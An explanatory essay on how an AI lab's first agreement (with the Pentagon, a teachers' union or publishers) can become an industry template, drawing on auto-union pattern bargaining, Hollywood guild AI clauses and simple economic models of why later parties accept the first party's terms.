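# How early agreements by AI labs become industry templates

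## What it takes for a first agreement to become a template

AI labs sign many kinds of agreement with outsiders, including licences to use newspaper archives, contracts to supply armed forces, safety pledges to governments, and pacts with trade unions. Most of these bind only the two parties that negotiate them. But the first agreement of a kind can shape later ones, because later parties ask for the same terms or learn that no others are on offer.

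In February 2026, OpenAI tried to turn its new agreement with the US Department of War (the Pentagon) into an industry template. The agreement let the department use OpenAI's models on classified networks. OpenAI wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it had asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI lab, partly to calm a dispute between the department and Anthropic, a rival lab. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought that "everyone should be willing to accept" the terms, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*. In May the department signed with seven companies, including OpenAI but not Anthropic, for "lawful operational use", as the German broadcaster DW reported.

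The other six may have followed OpenAI, or the department may have wanted that phrase from everybody and would have got it without OpenAI's help. Most of the difficulty in this subject is telling these two explanations apart.

### Targets, followers and holdouts

An agreement is a template when later parties adopt its terms because it came first, not merely because they face the same circumstances. The party that negotiates first is called the target, a term from pattern bargaining, in which a union settles with one employer and then demands the same terms from the others. *Pattern Bargaining* (Marshall and Merlo, 1999) describes three features of the practice: the union negotiates with firms one at a time, chooses the order, and uses its agreement with the target as the pattern for the rest. In the strictest version, the union makes every later firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer of the target's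 terms. A follower is a party that later receives an offer of the target's terms, and a holdout is a party that refuses terms others have accepted.

AI labs now play these roles. In September 2026 Microsoft accepted a binding 30-page agreement on AI in schools with the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a US union with about 1.9 million members. Education Week (2026) reported that the union's president, Randi Weingarten, told reporters "We want it to be an industry standard" and was still negotiating with OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic signed in November. *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students* (Gecker, 2026) reported that Google, the dominant supplier of education technology to American schools, had not said by mid-September whether it would offer similar protections. Microsoft was therefore the target and Anthropic a follower, while Google was not quite a holdout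 because it had neither agreed nor refused. A company can play different roles in different negotiations, and Anthropic is a holdout at the Pentagon.

Lock-in means that terms persist after the reasons for them have changed. The school agreement partly guards against this by lapsing after two years unless both sides renew it in writing.

### Who sits across the table

Content owners, such as newspapers and book publishers, want payment for the text that labs use and some say over how labs use it, and they can pursue both by licence or by lawsuit. Columbia Journalism Review counted nearly twenty media groups with OpenAI licences while other publishers were suing Perplexity and Cohere, two smaller AI companies. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* notes that the most visible licences are confidential bilateral deals with the major AI companies. Because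 of this confidentiality, outsiders often cannot compare the terms to find out whether one licence served as the model for another.

Governments want to use AI models, as the Pentagon does, and they also want labs to prevent harm. The accord that President Trump signed with technology leaders in September 2026 addresses the second goal. It has four substantive points in fewer than 400 words, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). It calls for "robust internal controls" in areas including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and asks firms to ensure that their systems do not hack others "in unintended ways".

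Unions want influence over how AI enters their members' work. In 2025, the AFT took money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to set up a training centre for teachers, the National Academy for AI Instruction. The union's *National Academy for AI Instruction FAQs* (2025) justified the partnership as "strategic necessity, not blind trust" and named job protection and the ethical use of AI among its aims. By 2026 the union also wanted terms it could enforce. Gioino's *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate* (2026) reported that the Microsoft agreement has ten protections, including a ban on selling student data and a 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches. It also reported that school districts can cancel contracts and seek damages if the company breaks the rules.

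### How terms travel

Terms can spread from a first agreement to later ones through four channels:

- One party bargains with many others in turn and carries the terms of the first deal to the next.
- Lawyers copy wording from an existing contract, because reusing it is cheaper and feels safer than drafting afresh.
- A clause in one deal ties it to others, for example a most-favoured terms clause, which promises a signatory any better terms that later parties receive.
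- A court or a legislature adopts the terms, so that they bind parties who never signed anything.

The channels overlap, and the school agreement touches all of them. The union went from Microsoft to Anthropic. The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) binds "any AI Provider" that the Academy engages, so the next company can sign it nearly as it stands. Its tying clause requires each signatory to make the protections available to any school district that asks for them. Microsoft went further and promised to apply them from November 1 to every district it works with, even if the district doesn't ask. Legislation is so far only a hope. Weingarten wants the standard written into law, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions, Anthropic sign binding AI safety and privacy pact for schools* (2026). If a state did that, Google would have to comply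 there whether or not it signed.

### Why similar agreements do not prove copying

Two contracts can match because one copied the other or because of a common cause, such as a shared law, price or pressure that led the parties to the same terms. If a privacy statute requires companies to report data breaches within 72 hours, contracts across the industry will include that deadline, regardless of who signed first.

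Political scientists met the same problem when they tried to explain why so many countries adopted free markets and democracy in the late twentieth century. In *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) take as their null hypothesis that governments decided independently. One well-known argument they discuss is that cheaper transport and communication made it more costly everywhere to keep an economy closed, so governments opened up without needing to watch one another. To show diffusion, a researcher has to show that domestic conditions alone cannot predict when each government acted.

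Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008), in *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, sharpened the worry with a mathematical model in which governments choose policies over two periods without knowing at first how well each policy works. In one version a government learns only from its own experience, and in the other it learns from its neighbours' experiments too. Policies that work tend to spread in both versions, and the results are similar enough that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments that never looked at each other.

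The same reasoning can be applied to the AI labs' school agreements. Microsoft and Anthropic signed about two months apart and under the same pressures. New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest US school districts, had just paused student use of AI for a year, and there was no federal law on AI in schools. Those pressures may well explain why both companies signed agreements that autumn. The law cannot explain the terms, which Elizabeth Laird of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Gecker go "above and beyond" legal requirements. The similarity between the two agreements also suggests a common source. Microsoft signed the *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* of the National Academy for AI Instruction, and Anthropic accepted a standard with the same name in November. Both standards ban the sale of student data and its use for targeted advertising,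 and both require plain-language explanations for families, as NJTODAY.NEWS reported.

Anthropic probably accepted the union's existing standard, or something close to it. It is less clear that Microsoft's coming first made the difference. The union was talking to all three labs during the same period, and if it brought the same draft to each, Anthropic might have signed much the same terms without the Microsoft deal. However, AFT described "months of intense negotiations" before the Microsoft announcement, which suggests that the company influenced the text. One result may be the exemption for general-purpose products for office work, communication, search and cloud computing, even where schools use them, though this is a guess from the wording. The exemption suits Microsoft very well and would also suit Google, which the union was courting too, but Anthropic has much less use for it. If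 Anthropic's agreement repeats it, that would suggest that the Microsoft agreement served as a template, and not just that both companies started from the same union draft.

### Four tests

Four questions help to decide whether an agreement really served as a template.

1. Did the first agreement come before the others?
2. Are the terms more alike than shared circumstances explain?
3. Did followers accept terms they would not otherwise have chosen?
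4. Did the terms outlast their reasons?

An agreement must come before later ones to be their template, but coming first is weak evidence that it was, because some agreement always comes first. A later contract should be dated from its drafting, not its signing, because a contract that lawyers had finished before the first deal became known cannot have been modeled on it.

The main evidence that a first agreement has become a template is that later agreements resemble it, and similar details are stronger evidence than similar headline figures. Erickson (1996), in *A Re-Interpretation of Pattern Bargaining*, argues that similar contract clauses are better evidence of pattern-following than similar wage levels, since clauses are what negotiators actually work on when they follow a pattern. Two agreements can have the same price because both follow the market, but they rarely share an odd exemption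 or an arbitrary number of days by accident. With many contracts to compare, economists can also estimate the spillover, or the effect of the first settlement on later ones, as Budd (1992) did for the United Auto Workers, the American car workers' union, in *The Determinants and Extent of UAW Pattern Bargaining*. AI labs have signed too few comparable agreements for that, and have kept too many of them confidential.

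Whether followers accepted unwelcome terms is harder to establish, because parties have reasons to misreport what they wanted. Simmons and colleagues cite a dispute over the International Monetary Fund, which lends to governments on conditions. The usual view is that the fund forces the conditions on borrowers, but the political scientist James Vreeland argues that governments often take the loans because they want somebody else to impose the conditions. A lab might likewise complain in public about a term it is glad to see its rivals accept. In the school case, the evidence suggests that the followers welcomed the terms, since OpenAI and Anthropic both praised Microsoft's agreement before signing anything. An agreement can still be a template when followers welcome its terms, which means that they found it convenient and nobody had to pressure them.

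It takes years to see whether an agreement's terms persist. For the school standard, the first real evidence should come in autumn 2028, when Microsoft's two-year term ends. Terms that survive because the original reasons for them still hold do not count as lock-in, so testing for lock-in requires knowing those reasons.

To illustrate the tests, suppose a lab licenses the archive of Harbour, a newspaper publisher, in January. In April Lakeside, a magazine publisher, sends the same lab a first draft of its own licence, and the two sign in July.

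| Term | Harbour, signed in January | Lakeside's draft, April | Lakeside, signed in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly fee per article | $1.00 | $1.20 | $1.05 |
| Deadline for reporting a data breach | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Longest excerpt a chatbot may show | 75 words | 300 words | 75 words |
| Time to delete copies when the licence ends | 45 days | left blank | 45 days |

Two of these numbers come from constraints that apply to Harbour but not to Lakeside. An older contract with a news agency forbids Harbour to license longer excerpts, and its ageing archive software needs 45 days to list every copy.

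Every term in the table passes the test of order, so order alone settles little. The terms differ on the test of likeness, because some similarities have other explanations. A statute sets the 72 hours, and the fees are close because the market rate is about a dollar an article, which other labs also pay. Nothing in Lakeside's own situation explains the 75 words or the 45 days, so those two terms must have come from Harbour's contract.

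Lakeside's agreement copied the 75-word limit and the 45-day term from Harbour's, but only the word limit put Lakeside at a disadvantage. Lakeside wanted a limit of 300 words because long excerpts sell subscriptions to its essays. The lab replied that Harbour had accepted 75 and that it would not reopen the point, and Lakeside gave in. Nobody argued about the 45 days, which the lab's lawyers copied from the file they had open because Lakeside had left a blank.

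Three years later, Harbour's contract with the news agency has expired, and Harbour renews its licence with a limit of 200 words. Lakeside renews at 75 words because the lab's standard form still has that limit. This is lock-in, and it affects a publisher that never had the original reason for the limit. The 72-hour deadline has lasted just as long, but the statute behind it is still in force, so its survival isn't evidence of lock-in.

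The case would be different if, in May, between Lakeside's draft and its signature, the insurer that covers most publishers against legal claims had announced that it would not cover excerpts longer than 75 words. Lakeside would have given up its 300 words just as unwillingly, and every figure in the table would be the same. But Lakeside would have accepted a 75-word limit even if Harbour had never signed anything, so Harbour's contract would no longer be a template for the word limit.

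## How unions spread one settlement across an industry

North American unions have deliberately carried terms from one employer to the next since the late 1940s, whereas the lab in the Harbour and Lakeside example carried terms between publishers partly by accident. The United Auto Workers (UAW) is a good test case because its pattern held for about three decades and then weakened, which lets us ask what changed. Three Hollywood unions offer a newer test because they have negotiated AI clauses with the same studios in quick succession.

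### A round of car talks

The UAW bargains with General Motors (GM), Ford and Stellantis, which owns Chrysler. The three contracts expire together, and a traditional bargaining round follows a set order. The clearest recent example comes from Canada, where autoworkers broke away from the UAW in 1985. Their union is now called Unifor, and *Under the Hood* (Savage and Gray, 2025) traces its 2023 talks with the same three companies.

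The union first chooses a target, usually a profitable company whose plans fit the union's aims. Unifor chose Ford, citing its healthy finances, its investments and its history of good labour relations. A weak company makes a poor target because it can't afford the terms the union wants from every company. Marshall and Merlo point out that the UAW never picked American Motors, a relatively inefficient carmaker. The target can also benefit from going first. According to Just Auto, the UAW chose Ford twice in a row in the 1990s as the most cooperative of the three Detroit carmakers, and Ford hoped to shape a pattern that would suit it better than it suited GM.

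Members then vote to authorise a strike, and the union sets a deadline. A strike at one company hurts it badly because its rivals keep selling cars, while the union has to support only that company's workers. Unifor's members voted in late August 2023, and Ford settled on September 19 after the union extended its deadline.

The target's workers then vote on the deal, and the union can use it as a pattern only if they accept it. The vote can be close. Only 54% of Unifor's members at Ford voted yes, and the skilled trades, such as electricians and toolmakers, voted no. In the UAW, a split like that can delay a contract. GM's workers passed their 2015 contract overall, but the skilled trades rejected it, and OnLabor (2015) reported that each group had to ratify separately.

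Once workers at the first company have ratified a contract, the union demands the same terms from the next company and threatens to strike if it refuses. Unifor named GM as its next target the day after the vote at Ford.

| Company | Strike | Tentative agreement (2023) | Members in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford (target) | none | September 19 | 54% |
| GM | 12 hours | October 10 | 80.5% |
| Stellantis | 7 hours | October 30 | 60% |

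Neither of the companies that bargained after Ford held out for a full day once its workers went on strike. Both already knew from Ford's agreement what Unifor would accept, and they knew the union could hardly take less without angering the workers at Ford.

Companies that follow a pattern don't sign identical contracts. In 2015 Ford's wages and benefits were close to GM's, but Ford added an $8,500 signing bonus and a $1,500 advance on profit-sharing. Unions can accept such differences as long as members believe they are getting the same deal. Savage and Gray quote the economist John Budd's remark that a pattern can work by "giving the impression everyone is treated equally", which prevents conflict between union branches.

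### How far the pattern travelled

The UAW also represents workers in many plants that don't make cars, so its contracts show how far a car settlement spread. Budd compiled two sets of UAW contracts from a wide range of industries, covering 1955–79 and 1987–90. For each bargaining round, he estimated how closely later settlements followed the target's in both wage levels and percentage raises.

The spillover was large and statistically significant in all years, but considerably smaller in 1987–90 than in 1955–79. In both periods, the size and industry of a bargaining unit (the group of workers under one contract) affected how closely it followed the pattern. A firm's financial health made little difference before 1980 but an important difference afterwards. This suggests that struggling firms followed the pattern about as closely as thriving ones before 1980, so many of them were probably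 paying more than they would have agreed to alone.

Inflation pushes up every wage settlement in the same round, so settlements could rise together even if unions weren't following a pattern. But inflation affects small plants as much as large ones, so it can't easily explain why pattern-following depended on a bargaining unit's size.

Benefits in car contracts often did not spread to bargaining units outside the industry. For *Variations from Pattern Bargaining* (1959), Alexander interviewed UAW officials in Detroit in 1953 and 1955 and examined 140 bargaining units outside the car industry. He looked for three benefits that car contracts had included for years: pensions, an escalator (which raises wages with the cost of living) and an improvement factor (a regular raise meant to let workers share in rising productivity). Of these units, 99 lacked at least one of the three benefits and 53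 lacked all of them.

| Employees in the unit | Units | Lacked at least one benefit | Lacked all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 to 1,000 | 39 | 23 | 3 |
| 50 to 200 | 61 | 48 | 26 |
| Under 50 | 30 | 28 | 24 |

Officials mentioned only a few cases of workers at these plants demanding what the carmakers paid. Alexander had expected such demands, since the plants were in the UAW's home city, where workers could easily hear what the carmakers paid. Far more often, officials described members who didn't want the pattern. Young workers who planned to leave saw little use in a pension. An official at one plant explained that only three people there had ten years' seniority.

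Other deviations came from the employer's side. One company's Southern competitors sold the same product so cheaply that it sometimes bought from them to fill its own orders, and the union settled for what the company could pay. Pensions were very expensive per worker at small plants. The union had little leverage at plants with unsteady work, because a strike is little threat to a company that is about to lay people off. If a plant belonged to a steel company, the UAW usually accepted the pattern the steelworkers' union had set there.

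The union allowed much of this openly. In 1950 its newspaper described three approaches to a contract, one of them without an escalator or an improvement factor, and left the choice to the local branches. So the count of 99 somewhat overstates how far the pattern failed. Some plants took cash or company-paid insurance in place of a pension, and the union didn't regard a one-year contract without an escalator as a deviation.

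Alexander also found the opposite case at several garages that GM owned, where workers had the same benefits as GM's even though the union's master contract with GM didn't cover them. Workers at similar garages with other owners did not have these benefits. The work itself can't explain the difference, so GM's contract was the template, although GM may simply have found it easier to run one set of benefits.

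By the 1990s few employers outside the car industry followed its union settlements. *Pattern Indifference* (Erickson and Mitchell, 1994) reports a telephone survey of people who set pay, conducted after GM settled with the UAW in the autumn of 1993. Many of them knew nothing about the settlement, and the paper concludes that big union settlements probably have no direct spillover outside their own industries. The survey is weaker evidence about the 1950s, when the pattern was stronger. It also doesn't rule out indirect effects, since an employer who has never heard of the GM deal may still match local wages that the deal has pushed up. But employers can't deliberately copy terms they haven't heard of, and the UAW's pattern reached a helmet maker or a floor-mat factory because a union official brought it there.

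### How the pattern weakened

*A Pattern of Retreat*, from the union activist magazine Labor Notes, says the turn to concessions began in 1979. Chrysler was close to bankruptcy and needed a government rescue, and the UAW gave up $203 million. Concessions at Ford and GM followed. By 1982 unions had conceded pay or work rules in steel, trucking, airlines, meatpacking and supermarkets, and dozens of them had reopened contracts before they expired.

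Pattern bargaining depends on the union choosing a strong company to go first. In 1979, the weakest of the three automakers went first because it was in trouble, and the other two then wanted the same terms. Settlements still spread much as before, but they now included union concessions. The UAW's 2007 pattern introduced a starting wage of $14 an hour and replaced pensions with retirement savings accounts for new workers.

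Competition from non-union companies did deeper damage. An employer can accept a high wage more easily if its rivals have to pay it too, but this no longer holds when most rivals have no union. The Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, once had more than 400,000 workers under its national freight agreement. By 2010 the agreement covered about 50,000, although freight trucking had employed 870,000 people in 2008. Labor Notes, an activist magazine, puts much of the blame on union leaders who gave in without a fight. I don't think that fully explains the decline, because leaders who fought harder would still have faced non-union competitors.

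Unions also began trying to equalise labour costs instead of wages. Pensions and health insurance cost more at a company with older workers, so equal wages no longer meant equal labour costs. Marshall and Merlo describe a shift in many industries from a pattern in wages to a pattern in costs, in which the union adjusts each company's wage so that an hour of work costs every company about the same. In cars and steel, the shift began in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Pattern bargaining continued, and in surveys from the decade up to 1996, about a quarter of US employers with union contracts said they intended to bargain a pattern contract within the next year.

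The UAW sometimes dropped the single target. In 2003 its president, Ron Gettelfinger, negotiated with all three carmakers at once, which the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank, praised as good for the companies and the union. Twenty years later Shawn Fain also bargained with all three at once, but with a much more aggressive aim. From September 15, 2023 the UAW struck selected plants and added more at whichever company was slowest to concede. Ford reached a tentative agreement on October 25, Stellantis on October 28 and GM on October 30. Savage and Gray still count this as pattern bargaining because the union sought a common standard, but the companies were competing to avoid the next strike and had no finished contract to copy until the last week.

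Fain's campaign also unsettled Unifor's traditional bargaining round. Unifor won raises of nearly 20% for production workers and 25% for skilled trades over three years, but many members were disappointed because the UAW, which did not have a contract yet, had at first demanded up to 46%. John D'Agnolo, who led Unifor's bargaining at Ford, complained that Canadian members compared their deal with that demand and forgot that their own wages started from a higher floor.

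John Howard's government outlawed pattern bargaining in Australia through its WorkChoices legislation, which took effect on March 27, 2006. Creane and Davidson, in *The Trade-Offs from Pattern Bargaining with Uncertain Production Costs*, attribute the ban to controversy over the practice's effect on wages. Union leaders believed that the government wanted to "irrevocably shift bargaining power in industrial relations to employers". These explanations are compatible because pattern bargaining raises wages partly by stopping employers from undercutting one another, and a ban lets them do so again. A ban may also help consumers, who in Creane and Davidson's model can do worse under pattern bargaining even when the companies and the union both prefer it.

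### AI clauses in Hollywood

Employers can also spread a settlement from one union to another. Creane and Davidson mention US airlines, where a settlement with the pilots can affect the pay of maintenance workers. Hollywood has the same structure. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the Directors Guild of America (DGA) and SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, bargain separately with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the studios, so the studios take part in all three negotiations.

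The Directors Guild of America settled first, in June 2023, while the writers were on strike. Its contract confirmed that generative AI could not take over members' duties and barred studios from using AI for creative elements without consulting the director. It also gave the guild two meetings a year about AI with the AMPTP, which represents the studios. Variety's *DGA Delivers Details of Contract Terms on Artificial Intelligence* suggested that the studios might try to apply the directors' terms to the other guilds.

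If the studios tried to extend the directors' deal to the writers, they had little success. The writers' 148-day strike ended in late September with a memorandum that DLA Piper (2023) dated to September 25. According to the guild's summary, reprinted in Showbiz411's *A.I. Banned*, AI can't write or rewrite a script, studios can't require writers to use AI software, and studios must disclose any AI-generated material they give writers. These rules go well beyond consultation. The promise of AI meetings at least twice a year is the only term that clearly resembles the directors' deal. The writers improved on it, because each company has to meet them separately on request.

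The actors settled in November after their own strike, and most of their AI terms covered a problem writers don't have, which is that studios can make digital replicas of an actor's face or voice. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024) explains that the studio owns the replica but needs the actor's consent to use it and, in most cases, has to pay again. But a producer could refuse to hire an actor who would not consent to a replica. SAG-AFTRA also told members that it could revisit AI training if the courts and the US Copyright Office found that training required consent.

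The 2026 round looks much more like a pattern. The writers went first this time, with an agreement dated April 4. The actors had a tentative deal by early May, and the directors reached theirs on June 9.

| Union | AI terms in 2023 | What 2026 added |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | No AI writing; no duty to use AI; disclosure; meetings twice a year | Notice of licences for AI training |
| SAG-AFTRA | Consent and usually pay for replicas; notice and bargaining over synthetic performers | Notice of licences for AI training; tighter rules on replicas and synthetic performers |
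| DGA | Members' duties stay with people; consultation; two meetings a year | Notice of licences for AI training; director's control of AI footage; paid skills programme |

All three unions kept their 2023 protections and gained closely matching requirements that studios tell them about licences for AI training. The contract in WGA (2026) requires a studio to notify the guild in writing if it licenses scripts to an outside company, for money, to train a public-facing, commercially available AI system. The guild can then ask for a confidential meeting about the licence, "including remuneration, if any". The actors' clause, as summarised in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), has the same limits and ends with the same phrase. The Miami Herald described the directors' version as notice when an employer licenses a director's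 work to train a system "to create new work", which is close to the writers' wording about "new outputs".

Because of those limits, a studio that trains its own model owes no notice under this clause, and neither does one that passes scripts to a sister company or licenses them for free. Nothing specific to writing requires these exceptions, so the writers' and actors' clauses almost certainly come from one text. It is less clear which side wrote it. The writers' memorandum labels the item as the guild's proposal 39, so the guild raised the subject, but the exceptions favour the studios and probably came from them. The studios might also have offered the actors this clause even if the writers had never signed it. I would still call the writers' contract a template, though with less confidence than in the case of GM's garages.

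The longer contract term also spread across the unions. Hollywood contracts usually last three years, but all three unions accepted four, as Associated Press (2026) reported. According to the writers' memorandum, the producers first proposed the longer term. The WGA told its members that it had agreed to the extra year in exchange for money for its health fund, which the deal should increase by at least $321 million. The directors also wanted health money, and DGA (2026) announced the largest contributions in the history of their plan. Each union therefore had its own reason to accept a longer contract, and the studios wanted one from all of them. As a result, AI terms from spring 2026 will govern film and television work until the middle of 2030, unless the parties reopen them.

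Other terms did not spread beyond the union that won them. SAG-AFTRA sought a payment for every synthetic performer that took a human role. The press nicknamed this payment the "Tilly Tax" after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that studio sources called it a nonstarter because the studios did not yet use synthetic performers. The union settled for a rule that a synthetic performer must bring "significant additional value", even compared with a digital replica of a real actor. The contract does not define the phrase. If the two sides disagree, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages above what a human actor would have earned.

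Another clause affects the union's power to win future patterns. Studios may not use an actor's replica during a strike if the use needs consent and the actor could have refused to work. Without that clause, a studio could keep filming with replicas while actors were on strike.

### Microsoft's agreements with unions

Microsoft also used one union agreement as a template for part of a later one. In June 2022, while it was buying the games company Activision Blizzard, it signed a neutrality agreement with the Communications Workers of America (CWA), promising not to oppose efforts by workers there to unionise. In December 2023 it announced a partnership on AI with the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. The partners promised to share information about AI with unions and to bring workers' views into the technology's development. The partnership also included a neutrality framework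 explicitly based on the CWA agreement.

The AI wording had a different origin. That same month the CWA announced AI terms for quality testers at ZeniMax, a games company owned by Microsoft, and these became part of a full contract in 2025. The terms repeat principles Microsoft had already published for its own AI work, such as fairness, transparency and accountability. They also require ZeniMax to notify the union when AI may affect its members' work and to bargain over the effects if the union asks.

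The actors' 2023 rule on synthetic performers also calls for notice and then bargaining. US labour law already obliges employers to bargain before they change working conditions, and lawyers who draft AI clauses start from that duty, so the similarity doesn't show that one contract copied the other. The teachers' school standard mainly concerns students and their data, so it has less in common with ZeniMax's terms, even though the American Federation of Teachers belongs to the AFL-CIO.

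### When patterns held

The car and trucking cases suggest that whether a pattern lasts depends most on how many competitors it covers. Companies put up with the UAW's pattern while their main competitors had to follow it too, and the Teamsters' pattern shrank once most freight companies could ignore it. Skilful bargaining could have delayed this, but I doubt it could have prevented it.

A union also needs a way to hurt a follower that refuses. GM and Stellantis each accepted Unifor's pattern after a strike of less than a day, whereas Alexander's plants with irregular work could easily withstand a strike. When a follower can refuse without much harm, the pattern does not bind it and the settlement depends on its own finances, as was increasingly the case in Budd's later period.

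The target's terms also have to suit the followers. In Alexander's study, all ten units with more than 1,000 workers had all three benefits from the car contracts, and most of the tiny ones had none. Hollywood's AI clauses followed a similar pattern. The requirement to give notice of a licence costs a studio very little and makes as much sense for actors as for writers, and it spread to all three unions in about two months. Only the actors got rules about replicas, and even they did not win the proposed payment for each synthetic performer.

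The American Federation of Teachers can't strike against Google, because its members work for school districts that buy Google's software. Two of Google's competitors have already signed the standard. If enough districts bought software only from companies that accepted the standard's terms, Google would face roughly the pressure that GM faced in October 2023.

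## Why later parties accept the first party's terms

The threat of a strike explains much of why later parties accept the first party's terms. When Unifor's members walked out in Canada in 2023, GM and Stellantis each settled within a day. But the threat doesn't explain why firms sometimes want their rivals to get the same terms, or why a party with little to fear signs a deal it dislikes. Economists explain those cases by looking at how one party's signature changes what the others stand to gain or lose.

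### Taking labour out of competition

Unions say that a common wage "takes labour out of competition", which matters to a firm at the bargaining table because its rivals can't then undercut it by paying their workers less.

Two firms sell the same product. Each worker makes one unit, wages are the only cost, and the price is 100 minus the firms' total output. If a firm makes x units and its rival makes y, the firm's profit is (100 − x − y − wage) × x, which is largest when x = (100 − y − wage) / 2. The rival does the same sum, and solving the two equations together gives:

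output = (100 − 2 × own wage + rival's wage) / 3

profit = output × output

Profit is the square of output because the gap between price and wage always equals the number of units the firm sells. Marshall and Merlo use a more general form of the same formulas, which allows firms to differ in productivity and products to differ from each other.

| Own wage | Rival's wage | Own output | Own profit |
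|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 16.7 | 277.8 |
| 44 | 50 | 20.7 | 427.1 |
| 44 | 44 | 18.7 | 348.4 |
| 50 | 44 | 14.7 | 215.1 |

A firm that gets its wage down from 50 to 44 gains about 149 in profit if it alone gets the cut, but only about 71 if its rival gets 44 too. A firm that expects the union to treat everyone alike therefore has less than half as much to gain from the cut, and will endure only a much shorter strike to get it.

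A costly safety duty hurts a lab less if its rival accepts it too. Suppose two AI labs each have a unit cost of 44, and a government asks one of them to run a safety check that raises its unit cost to 50. The lab loses about 133 if it accepts alone and about 71 if its rival follows, so almost half of the loss from accepting alone comes from the advantage it gives the rival. OpenAI's request that the Pentagon offer the same terms to every lab fits this logic, to the extent that the terms cost OpenAI anything. But the lab still loses about 71 when its rival follows, so expecting the rival to follow makes it less resistant to the duty, not eager to accept it.

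The effect is weaker when the products differ. If the products are unrelated, a rival's wage makes no difference at all.

The example shows why a target signs more readily when it expects others to follow, but not why they follow. Once the target has accepted 50, a rival still paying 44 earns 427 and would lose about 149 by accepting 50 as well, twice what the target expected to lose. On these numbers, the rival has more reason to resist than the target had, so something else must lead it to accept.

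### How the order of bargaining changes the wage

Marshall and Merlo compare several ways for one union to bargain with two firms. The union wants the largest total wage bill. Each negotiation ends at the Nash bargaining solution, a standard prediction from game theory. This is the wage that maximizes the product of the firm's profit and the union's gain over its fallback. If talks with a firm fail, that firm produces nothing, and the union falls back on the wages it can get from the other firm, which now has the market to itself.

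For the two firms in the example, their formulas give these results:

| Way of bargaining | Target's wage | Follower's wage | Target's profit | Follower's profit | Union's wage bill | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms at once | 25.0 | 25.0 | 625 | 625 | 1,250 | 50.0 |
| One after the other, separate wages | 30.5 | 27.7 | 495 | 625 | 1,372 | 52.7 |
| Pattern: follower must match | 36.0 | 36.0 | 455 | 455 | 1,536 | 57.3 |

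The wages differ because a concession by the target affects its rival's wage differently in each case. When the union bargains with both firms at once, a concession by one doesn't change the other's wage. When the union bargains with them in turn, the follower's wage rises by 50 cents for each dollar the target concedes, and under a pattern it rises by the full dollar. The target concedes most readily under a pattern because doing so puts it at no disadvantage to its rival.

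The fourth method, a pattern in costs, differs from a wage pattern only when one firm is more productive than the other. If each of the target's workers makes one unit and each of the follower's makes 0.8, an extra dollar on the common wage adds $1 to the target's unit cost and $1.25 to the follower's. The target's output falls by a quarter of a unit and the follower's by half a unit. If the follower's workers were only half as productive as the target's, the target's output would not fall, because its gain from the follower's higher costs would exactly offset the effect of its own.

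Under a wage pattern, the more efficient firm is the softer bargainer, so the union picks it as the target. In American aerospace the target was usually Boeing, which Marshall and Merlo describe as the most efficient producer. In steel it was three large producers that negotiated together. The union doesn't want to push this too far, because it earns less as the weaker firm shrinks and the industry moves closer to monopoly. Once the productivity gap is wide enough, the union does better with a pattern in costs.

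### Can the follower refuse?

Both firms in the table earn less under the pattern than under either alternative. Creane and Davidson argue that the follower should refuse, because the union's take-it-or-leave-it offer is not credible.

In the example, suppose the target has signed at 36 and the follower turns down the same wage. If the union walks away, the target becomes a monopolist and the union's wage bill is about 1,152. If the union reopens talks instead, the formulas give the follower a wage of about 30.5 and the union a wage bill of 1,464. The union gains by backing down, and the follower earns 625 instead of 455. The target still has to pay the higher wage, and its profit falls to 381. A target that foresaw this would never have agreed to 36, so the talks would reach the same outcome as separate bargaining.

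Marshall and Merlo argue that existing firms may accept an industry pattern, with its high common wage, because it keeps newcomers out. If a third firm enters and the union bargains with each firm in turn, the newcomer can negotiate last, get the lowest wage and earn about 352. If it has to accept an industry pattern, it earns about 223. With a start-up cost of 300, say, it would enter only in the first case. The two existing firms would each earn 360 under a pattern that kept it out, which is more than any of the three earns when the union bargains in turn. The union also does slightly better, with a wage bill of 1,635 instead of 1,616.

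Creane and Davidson reply that pattern bargaining prevailed in American cars and steel, where there was little worry about new domestic firms. The argument they are answering also works only if new firms hire union workers at the union wage, which the trucking companies that undercut the Teamsters' freight agreement did not do.

Simpler methods can keep the offer fixed. Some Las Vegas casinos sign "me too" agreements, which bind them in advance to whatever a group of other casinos negotiates with the union. The union's fear of angering the target's workers, as at Ford in Canada, can have a similar effect. Marshall and Merlo also considered a most-favoured terms clause for the target, and found that the union could always do at least as well with one of the four basic methods.

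### When firms and unions both want a pattern

Creane and Davidson's own explanation assumes that firms choose a way of bargaining before they know which of them will be stronger. They base this assumption on the American car industry, where the position of most efficient firm among the three big carmakers changed 12 times between the 1960s and the late 1990s. A firm in that situation might accept a system that hurts it in good years if the system protects it in bad ones.

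Pattern bargaining raises the average wage, while separate bargaining lets the union demand what each firm can bear. Firms dislike both effects. When the firms are similar, the union gains little from making different demands of each, so the firms prefer separate talks and the union prefers a pattern. These preferences tend to reverse as the firms become less alike.

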